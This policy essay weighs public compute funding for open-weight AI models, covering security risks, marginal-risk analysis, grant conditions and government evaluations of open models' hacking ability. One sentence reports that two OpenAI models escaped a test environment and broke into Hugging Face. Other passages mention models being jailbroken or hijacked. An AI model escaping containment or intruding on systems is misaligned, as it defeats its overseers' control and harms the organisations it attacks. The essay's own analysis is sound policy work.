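Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's business often predicts its view of open weights. Chip makers gain when more people train and run models, and cloud companies gain when customers rent machines to do it. Public spending on compute would benefit them even more directly, since developers who won grants would probably spend the money on Nvidia or AMD chips or on cloud computing. OpenAI and Google are less obvious supporters because they mainly sell access to closed models, although Google also runs a large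 cloud business. These interests don't make the signatories' arguments wrong, but they do make a long list of signatures weak evidence that the public would get good value for its money.

### Weights as a public good

Tan and colleagues come closest to a direct argument for public spending. Published weights are a public good in the economic sense, because one person can use them without leaving less for others and nobody can be prevented from using them. A company cannot charge for each copy, so it has less reason to produce them than their value to everyone would justify. This is the usual argument for funding public goods with taxes.

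Tan and colleagues add that large models are only "impure" public goods, because running the free weights still costs money. They compare this to a library whose books are free to all but whose catalogue has grown so large that, in practice, only people who can afford a guide can find anything to read.

A training grant therefore pays for too little. Tan and colleagues want public money to cover running and adapting models, collecting data and maintaining the whole system, as well as pre-training. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and nonprofits, would host the models. Some of this already exists on a small scale. The US National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers experiment on the inner workings of large open models without owning the machines needed to run them, and the nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility uses donated compute to give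 free access to models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Public hosting has one safety advantage over a training grant, because the host can refuse harmful requests on its own machines, although anyone can still run the same weights elsewhere.

They compare monthly downloads in January 2026 to show that openness alone isn't enough. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and 170,000 for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B. They take this as a sign that well-funded companies produce the open models people want. Their best evidence for public compute is LAION, a nonprofit that trained models linking language to images and sound on public supercomputers. Its audio model, CLAP, had 14 million downloads a month.

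Public projects to build large language models have been less successful so far. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, recently received more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. Tan and colleagues concede that its models are still unremarkable compared with Qwen or DeepSeek. It is early to judge the project, and Lambert's 10,000 chips would supply 10 million chip-hours in only six weeks.

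One objection is that the market already does this job, since many companies host open models cheaply. Tan and colleagues reply that companies can change their minds. Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code service in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly turned towards closed models. This reply is stronger for future models than for existing ones, because other hosts can keep running weights that are already public if the licence allows it.

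They also accept that public technology projects are often slow and badly run, and point to GPS and the internet as exceptions. They would start by redirecting money that governments already spend on AI. They write that open models are often less safe than closed ones because volunteers and poorly funded groups cannot keep up the necessary testing. Public funding could pay for that work, and the funder could require developers to allow audits.

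### The argument from security

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open models are harder to control than closed ones. But most of the capable open models are Chinese, and people in many countries already build on them. An American ban on open models would leave those people with no American alternative, so Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

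Hedlin thinks America is well placed to make open models safer, with about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity, by one estimate, and a strong record in safety research. American developers could look for ways to remove dangerous abilities from a model before release, or build safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and each new release would spread these methods. The government could also share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also thinks that having advanced open models would help America diplomatically, because if it proposed safety rules for such models without having any, China might see the rules as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

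There is some evidence that the choice of model matters for safety. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites US government tests in which Chinese models were much easier than American ones to hijack or to talk out of their safeguards. A business that switched to a more resistant model would be better protected, but a person planning an attack can download both models and use the more dangerous one. Hedlin's argument is therefore more convincing about accidents and hijacking than about deliberate misuse. It also depends on safeguards that still work after a model is released, which he expects American researchers to develop.

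Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment rather than compute grants. The government would promise to pay a set sum to any American developer whose open model meets published standards of performance and safety. Suppose it promised $1 billion and three laboratories tried, but only one met the standards. The government would pay only that one, whereas with compute grants it would have paid for all three attempts. It would also test a model's safety before paying. But a laboratory would have to find the compute first, so the promise would mostly help those that can borrow or raise capital against it. Hedlin thinks the total commitment would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. He also wants federal agencies to prefer American open models where they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and he suggests that closed laboratories sell open ones the right to distil their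 models.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal has a similar aim but does not require public compute. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats, including the copying of their models. Under the proposal, Congress would grant this protection to laboratories that agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

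## The case against paying for open-weight models with public compute

One argument against paying for open-weight models with public compute is that a government that pays for a dangerous release shares responsibility for the harm. Another is that companies already publish large models, so a grant may pay for something the public would have had for free. The two arguments apply in opposite circumstances. A grant wastes money but adds little danger if a company was about to publish an equally capable model anyway. Otherwise, the grant produces something new, along with any new danger the model brings.

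### Paying for a release and permitting one

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues warned early of this danger in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They expected some models would soon be too risky to publish, "at least initially", because people could remove the safeguards or train the models further for attacks. They thought such models might become safe to publish once society had better defences, and they did not think the models of 2023 had clearly reached that level of risk.

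The same view appears in three more recent papers, none of which opposes open weights in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it "irresponsible" to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would rule out open weights only for the most capable of its three tiers of models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie each release to concrete safety tests and defer releases that cannot yet be made safely.

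These works are mostly about what developers should release and what regulators should allow. Funding a release involves a government more directly than permitting one. A government may permit a risky release because a ban would be hard to enforce or would restrict legitimate research, and the developer still decides whether to publish. When a government awards a grant, it chooses the project. It could refuse without restricting the developer, who would still be free to raise money elsewhere, and it could set conditions before the model is trained. If the developer could not have found the money elsewhere, the release happens because of the grant.

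The people harmed by a publicly funded open-weight model may have had no say in funding it. Suppose a government pays $100 million towards a model, and criminals use a modified copy to shut down hospitals in another country. The patients did not elect that government, and it cannot recall the model the way it could close an unsafe bridge it had funded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open model to do harm. The criminals may be impossible to find, and a small developer may be unable to pay compensation.

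One objection is that this reasoning would also condemn public funding for GPS and the early internet, since criminals use both. A grant that contributes to harm is wrong only if the harm is foreseeable and large compared with the benefits. The security argument therefore applies only to models with serious dangerous abilities, and has little force against a grant for a small model that describes images.

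A funder commits compute before anyone can test the finished model. Abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly during training, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that improvements made after release can make a model much more capable than its safety tests showed. A funder who promises publication at the start therefore accepts a risk that nobody has measured.

### Attackers and defenders

Supporters of open weights answer that publication also helps defenders. Seger and colleagues examine this using five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

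- whether attackers and defenders could get the knowledge without publication
- how well each side can use it
- how many extra people would work on defences
- whether effective fixes exist
- how easily those fixes reach everyone who needs them

Ordinary software does well on these factors. Attackers often find flaws anyway, a patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. AI models do worse, because developers often cannot locate the source of a fault and their fixes tend to be partial. Users also have less reason to install these fixes, because a safety update often removes something the model could do, while a software patch usually improves the product for its user.

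Misusing a model is also cheap compared with training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, while the chips to run it rented for about $4 an hour. An attacker who needs to find only one flaw in a power company's software may not need to rent them for long.

Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against it, because closed models refused much of the defensive work. According to Brookings, the intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. The break-in shows that defenders need capable models that will do security work, but a company could also meet that need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted closed model.

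*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), written by an employee of a company that serves open models, argues that the systems inside leading laboratories are the urgent danger because they are far more capable. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about AI improving itself beyond human control, but it does not address the worry about criminals, who can do harm with a model well behind the frontier.

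Evidence from biology supports both sides. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how in biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The highest-scoring models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. But open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b, so on this test its release added little to what people could already download.

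### Would refusal leave users with Chinese models?

Hedlin's warning that a ban would leave users with Chinese open models can also answer the security argument. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that American businesses, researchers and government organisations increasingly build on Chinese models. Refusing to fund American models would not remove the security risk.

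*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts a version of this reply into mathematics. It considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute for the model in question, and compares an open release with safeguards, O, with keeping the model under control, C:

W(O) − W(C) = (Δb + Δh − Δm) / ρ − ΔI

Here W is welfare, Δh is the harm defenders prevent in each period because they have the model, Δm is the added harm from opportunistic misuse, and Δb is the change in other benefits. Dividing by ρ, which works like a discount rate, turns these continuing flows into a present value. ΔI is the extra one-time welfare loss from release. The hostile state's own attacks do not appear because the state is assumed to be equally capable either way.

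Suppose the yearly figures are $20 million for Δb, $30 million for Δh and $40 million for Δm, the cost of misuse, with ρ at 5 per cent and ΔI at $100 million. The net flow of $10 million a year is worth $200 million, so release produces a net gain of $100 million. If misuse costs $46 million a year instead, the flow is worth only $80 million and release produces a net loss of $20 million, so a fairly small error in estimating misuse can reverse the answer.

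The equation applies to a model that already exists. A funder also has to count the cost of the grant and the chance that someone would have published a similar model anyway. In the first example, with a one-in-four chance that no such model would appear without public money, the expected gain would be $25 million, too little to justify a $100 million grant.

Hedlin's reply also weakens as the subsidised model improves. A model that only matches Chinese open models gives a hostile state almost nothing new. But if the model is clearly better, as its supporters hope, the state can download it too, and the assumption behind the equation fails. The model could still be better in ways that do not help attackers, such as being harder to hijack.

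Refusing a grant is also different from banning a model, and much of Hedlin's case is against bans. Without public money, American users would still have alternatives to Chinese models as long as American companies published comparable ones.

### What companies already publish

American and European companies published several very large models in 2026. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 at the end of October. Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion.

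Amazon (2026) compared these models on public tests and on AI SWE, a private set of coding tasks drawn from its own businesses. The figures below are the percentage of tasks each model solved at the first attempt. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a leading Chinese open model, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed American one.

| Model | AI SWE | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
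| Mistral Large 4 | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 |

Benchmark results depend on how a tester sets up the model. Mistral, for instance, cites a score of 41 per cent for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above Amazon's figure. Still, Ergo is competitive with the best Chinese open models, and Amazon paid for it. Under its licence, anyone can modify and redistribute Ergo for free, even in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable-use policy (Paul, 2026, *Amazon launches Ergo*).

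Mistral's experience complicates the case for large grants. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company trained Large 4 in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres. That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, little more than half of what the public consortium OpenEuroLLM received. Mistral's chips may well be faster, and the figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the comparison still suggests that public projects lack more than computing time. Mistral also planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing the weights.

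These companies have commercial reasons to give models away. Open models attract customers for Nvidia's and Amazon's chips and cloud computing, and Amazon optimised Ergo to run on its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. Mistral sells customised systems to governments and businesses that want to control their own AI. If free weights help a company sell something else, it can profit from publishing them without a subsidy.

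Supporters of public compute answer that companies publish irregularly, and Meta's record supports this. In late July 2026, Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* reported that Meta had largely given up on open models and was unlikely to open its Muse Spark line soon. Meta released Muse Spark Open less than three months later. It kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, quotes the company's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as saying that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. Outsiders failed to predict this release and would probably be no better at predicting when such releases will stop.

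Companies could stop releasing open-weight models, since they can sell access to their best models instead, as Lambert warned. Ergo is Amazon's first open-weight model of its own, so Amazon has no record of repeated releases. But a government does not have to pay for models now to prepare for this. It could expand general research computing, which is useful either way, and assign some of it to open models if companies withdrew. The weakness of this plan is speed, since a government with machines but no experienced team would need time to produce a good model.

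The objection about training data is stronger. Amazon, Meta and Mistral released open-weight models that were not fully open. Ai2 and the Swiss team behind Apertus release fully open models, but they depend heavily on public support. The private-supply argument therefore works well against subsidies for large models that people mainly want to use, but is much weaker against smaller grants for fully open models built for research.

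### Buying access instead of weights

A government could also pay for researchers to use closed models. *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), a letter from OpenAI to the White House science office, proposes a National Frontier AI Access Allocation. Researchers at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits would receive a share of time on advanced AI systems, as astronomers receive telescope time. They could get access easily and use it for open-ended exploration as well as defined projects.

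In May 2026 OpenAI made a different request, asking the leaders of Congress for "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026), a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that would let the government run frontier models itself for national security. Lehane compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency oil stock. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which already had a suitable supercomputer and so could run OpenAI's o3 securely when the model became available.

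OpenAI would profit from both proposals because it sells access to closed models. Park also suggests that the government pay for part of the capacity of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Lehane's letter promotes a company programme that gives verified defenders its most advanced cybersecurity models. But Park also supports NAIRR, which would help researchers who never use an OpenAI product. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by letting researchers spend their allocation with any provider, including companies that host open models.

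Buying access has a clear safety advantage, because the provider can monitor use and cut off a user who seems to be planning an attack. The public can also benefit from the results without having the tool. Seger and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that could also design poisons. A few authorised people could run it in a controlled setting, and the resulting medicines could be made available to everyone.

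Some research can't be done this way. Seger and colleagues sort safety research into several kinds by the access each needs, and the last row adds another kind suggested by Ai2's work.

| Research | What it needs | Would ordinary paid access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do | Questions and answers | Often |
| Changing a model's behaviour by further training | Fine-tuning | Sometimes, if the provider allows enough control |
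| Studying a model's inner workings | Weights and internal signals | No |
| Studying how training produces abilities | Training data and copies saved during training | No, and published weights are not enough either |

Fine-tuning through a company's service can leave researchers unsure what they are measuring. Seger and colleagues cite a team that left some OpenAI models out of an experiment because it could not tell whether the models differed only in the kind of training under study. In 2023, Seger and colleagues also thought that lack of access to the largest models was not yet holding back research on how models work internally, because the methods were too immature to use on models that large. That will become less true as the methods improve.

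Paid access can also disappear. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, on 12 June 2026 a Commerce Department export-control order led to an 18-day worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A laboratory running an experiment on either model would have had to stop, while one working with downloaded weights could have continued.

Gated download, in which the developer gives the weights only to researchers it has checked, would suit some of this research. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users. Universities could then study a model's inner workings without its developer publishing it. But each extra copy makes a leak more likely. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and a week later the weights were on the open internet.

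## The case for support with conditions

A government could also fund open-weight models on the condition that developers release the weights only after a model passes a safety test. Most proposals for conditions on open models offer developers something other than compute in return, or nothing, but they show what such a bargain could look like. They differ in whom they would bind, when the conditions would apply and what the developer would get.

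### Anthropic's position

Anthropic explained in late July 2026 why it had not signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban. In a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic denied that it had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. He also thought a ban on business use would do nothing to prevent attacks, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

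Amodei wants mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model might act against its developer's intentions). He welcomes proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He also wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

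He disagrees with the letter about defence. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to put in place. But he wants tests to settle whether open models add to the risk, and he accepts that new training methods may make them safer. He says testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks it might, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

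The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Suppose a laboratory with little revenue spends $200 million a year on research and receives another $100 million in public compute. It could train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and still fall outside the rules, however dangerous the model was. The framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Until then, a condition in the grant could cover developers that the general rule missed.

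The proposals also differ in what happens after a bad result. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the start. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator could not block a release under a framework OpenAI published in June. The difference matters more for open models because one remedy in Anthropic's framework, restricting access to a model already in use, is impossible once the weights are public.

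Many critics see Anthropic's stance as commercial. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the company had released no open-weight models, and that its refusal to sign the letter led the White House adviser David Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to defend its business. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar charge. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls Anthropic's distillation policy an indirect way to eliminate its main open competitors, but it endorses the company's call for testing and proposes letting any model that passes into the American market.

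The exemption for small developers is evidence against the commercial reading. But even a testing rule that treated everyone alike would give closed companies one advantage, because they can respond to a bad test result by monitoring their users more closely, while an open developer has to change the model or withhold it. The advantage reflects a real difference in risk, and Anthropic would also benefit from it.

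Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed another version of the testing rule. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for a standards body that would test all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

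### Open weights in return for antitrust protection

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a trade to address the opposite problem, that closed laboratories publish too little. The laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security. Under the proposal, laboratories that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

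The schedule matters because American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business cannot plan around the next one. The leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. The safe harbour would let them work together to counter it. The public would get American models that many companies could host, and competition among them would push prices towards the cost of computing.

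Laboratories could refuse the trade, so it would work only if they valued the safe harbour more than keeping their weights private. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration has dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes a request broad enough to cover a coordinated slowdown of AI development. An exemption limited to sharing information about security threats would be easier to defend, but it might not be enough to persuade a company to give away a model it could sell.

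The schedule could also conflict with the evaluation. Suppose a laboratory has promised a model every June, and this year's model fails. If the laboratory keeps its legal protection anyway, one that would rather sell access has a reason to want its models to fail. If it loses the protection, it has a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. To address the second problem, Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones to developers at random when the stakes are high.

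A less risky version would ask closed laboratories to release only small models. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a legal duty to release small counterparts of large models, with limits on their size and on who can use them. It cites evidence that findings from small models often carry over to large ones. These releases would help science more than businesses that want an alternative to the best Chinese models.

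The table compares these bargains with Hedlin's advance market commitment and with a similar bargain for compute.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What triggers the duty | What the developer must do | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing rule | Large developers, ideally in every country | Building a sufficiently capable model | Test the model and have an outsider evaluate it | Nothing |
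| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of frontier models from any country | Reaching a benchmark for frontier ability | Submit the model before release and, later, pass | Access to the American market |
| Manhattan Institute's trade | Laboratories that choose the safe harbour | Using the legal protection | Publish capable models on a schedule, after evaluation | Freedom to cooperate on security |
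| Hedlin's advance market commitment | American open developers that want the payment | Claiming the payment | Meet standards of performance and safety | Cash on delivery |
| Compute bargain | Developers that accept public compute | Accepting the grant | Pass an evaluation before publishing | Chip-hours |

### Compute as the benefit

If the government offered compute instead of antitrust protection, it would attract different laboratories. The companies that want antitrust protection already have large clusters, while many open developers are short of chips. Open developers also want to publish, so they would have a reason to pass the evaluation, whereas a closed laboratory might prefer to fail. But wanting to publish would also give open developers a reason to look for a lenient evaluator, so the funder should choose the evaluator.

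Compute has one disadvantage as a bargaining tool. A government can withdraw legal protection at any time, but a developer has used most of its chip-hours before anyone can test the finished model. The funder could reduce this problem by releasing the compute in instalments. For example, it could award 10 million chip-hours, releasing 2 million for a small version of the model and another 6 million after an evaluator has tested that version. It would hold back the last 2 million until the full model passes, and the developer could then use them to run the model or start the next one. If the full model fails, the funder will have provided 8 million chip-hours, worth $16 million to $24 million at $2 to $3 an hour, and the developer will lose the last 2 million.

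Hedlin's commitment would avoid this loss. But he notes that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because investors expect less profit from a model whose weights are free. Providing compute in instalments, with a cash payment for passing, would help such a laboratory start and still leave the funder with something to withhold.

The grant agreement would also have to settle what happens to a model that fails. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, describes several stages short of full release. A developer can offer a model through a monitored service, let users fine-tune it on the developer's machines, or give vetted safety researchers access to its inner workings. The company's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". Under a similar rule, the public would still get some use out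 of a model too dangerous to publish. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. A funder would need to decide that before training began, because a developer with a finished model would have a strong interest in the answer.

Thinking Machines followed a version of these conditions voluntarily. Before it released its two Inkling models, four outside organisations tested one of them, Inkling, and the company examined what both could do with their safeguards removed. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But the company made the final judgement itself, as open-weight developers generally do. Transformer points out that these developers have no shared standards.

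Existing programmes attach weaker conditions. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. Organisations that contribute a model must document how they developed its training data and evaluation methods, according to ExecutiveGov. Documentation helps outsiders judge a model, but a contributor could meet the requirement by honestly documenting poor tests. Thinking Machines offers grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Those grants pay for safety work directly and do not depend on how a developer releases its model.

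A funder could also require developers to spend part of each grant on safety. Without such a condition, cheaper compute could make models less safe even if developers spent more on safety than before. A simple formula shows how:

safety = S / K^θ

K is the compute spent on making the model more capable, S is the compute spent on making it safe, and θ measures how quickly the need for safety work grows with K. If a grant multiplies both K and S by *g*, safety changes by a factor of *g*^(1−θ). With *g* = 4 and θ = 1.5, safety falls by half. A developer that had spent 5 per cent of its compute on safety would have to spend about 9 per cent to keep the model as safe as before, and the grant's terms could require that share. If θ were below 1, the grant would make the model safer without any condition. Nobody has a good estimate of θ, so any fixed percentage would be partly a guess.

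### Objections from supporters of openness

Conditions fall hardest on small developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder, according to Axios. If an evaluation costs $500,000, it would take up 0.5 per cent of a $100 million grant but a quarter of a $2 million one. Sacks and other critics warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). A funder can meet much of this objection by paying for the evaluation and exempting models clearly weaker than those already available.

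Some supporters of open weights think the tests are a poor fit for open models. The Trump administration left open-weight models out of the voluntary federal testing programme it set up in the summer of 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends that choice, arguing that treating open and closed models identically would create paperwork "without producing equal protection". Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is indeed of little use when users can remove the refusals. That is a good reason to test open models differently, but not to exempt them. Hedlin, who strongly supports American open models, also expects them to need separate safety rules.

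Developers could also take their projects to other funders. A chip maker or a foreign government might offer compute with no safety test, and developers who expected to fail one would have the most reason to accept. The condition would then keep public money out of the most dangerous models but would not prevent their release. A developer could also take the grant and avoid the condition by running its experiments, which use most research compute, on public machines and then training the final model on private ones. The condition would therefore have to cover any model that came out of the funded work, wherever the developer trained it.

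### Objections from the security side

Conditions on American grants apply only to models that the government funds. They could not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, and they would not affect an American company that paid for its own model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, therefore wants Congress to require testing for all AI models and to ban dangerous ones that fail.

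MacCarthy thinks a ban on a published model would be partly enforceable, because most people get the weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, and American law can reach both. Determined users could still go abroad, so he also wants cooperation with China. He argues that the United States would have more to bargain with if it made safety testing a condition of access to its market, and that it gives China less reason to cooperate by excluding open models.

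A condition on compute is much easier to introduce, since an agency can often write it into a grant without a new law. But if a funded model is no more capable than Kimi K3, it will probably pass any test based on marginal risk, and the condition will change little.

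## How much capability publicly funded compute would add

A publicly funded open-weight model spreads a dangerous ability only if it gives people that ability sooner than they would otherwise get it. The best open models already come from companies that do not depend on the grants described here, and these companies release better models every few months. The effect of a grant depends on how far those models trail closed ones and whether a funded model could narrow that gap.

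### From marginal risk to months

Kapoor and colleagues designed a marginal-risk test that covers one threat at a time. In 2024 they worked through the example of attackers using AI to find software flaws. The table lists their findings beside the questions a funder would need to ask about a grant.

| Step | Finding software flaws, as judged in 2024 | Question about a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search | Which ability, and who would use it? |
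| Existing risk | Attackers need only one flaw and already have automated tools | What can they do with today's open models? |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders' own searches | How quickly do defenders fix what they find? |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of success with an open model | Would the funded model make the ability free sooner, and by how many months? |
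| Ease of defence | The same models help defenders | What could defenders do in those months? |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep the better tools and use them | How reliable are the estimates? |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case, but a lot for fake sexual images of real people. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

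The test doesn't have to compare a release with the present. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, and a funder needs one: the world in which the government does not pay. That world includes every open model that other developers will have published by the time the funded one is ready. The added risk then becomes a matter of timing:

months brought forward = max(0, L₀ − L₁)

L₀ is how many months after the first closed model the best open model would gain the ability if there were no grant. L₁ is the same lag for the funded model. If L₀ is six months and L₁ is four, the grant brings free access forward by two months. If L₁ is eight, the grant doesn't bring free access forward, because people will already have the other open model.

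A funder cannot know L₁ in advance. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-four chance of trailing by four months and otherwise trails by eight. Using its average lag of seven months would give an effect of zero, but one time in four the grant brings access forward by two months, so the expected effect is half a month.

The formula counts only the funded model. If its developer publishes a training method that helps the leading open company cut its lag from six months to five, the grant has brought the ability forward by a month, even though the funded model never led. The formula also leaves out the benefits of release and any dangers nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same two gaps in their own test.

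### The British study of hacking skills

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of leading AI models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, estimates how many months open models lag behind closed ones. The testers give an open model a set of tasks, find a closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases. They chose two Chinese models that were candidates for the best open model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

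Both models had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws in programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. AISI rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

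AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this test, while AISI's headline figure for open models is four to seven months.

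The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker but much cheaper model can afford many more attempts, and a lag measured in months does not reflect that advantage.

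The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI has only a few such networks and treats them as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks. When a model stalls, AISI cannot tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspects that open models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well than closed ones. AISI did not try to maximise the open models' performance, so it may slightly underestimate them. It also warns against applying its results to other fields, such as biology.

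In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps, and AISI did not predict how soon open models would make similar ones.

### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier when it appeared on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published the weights.

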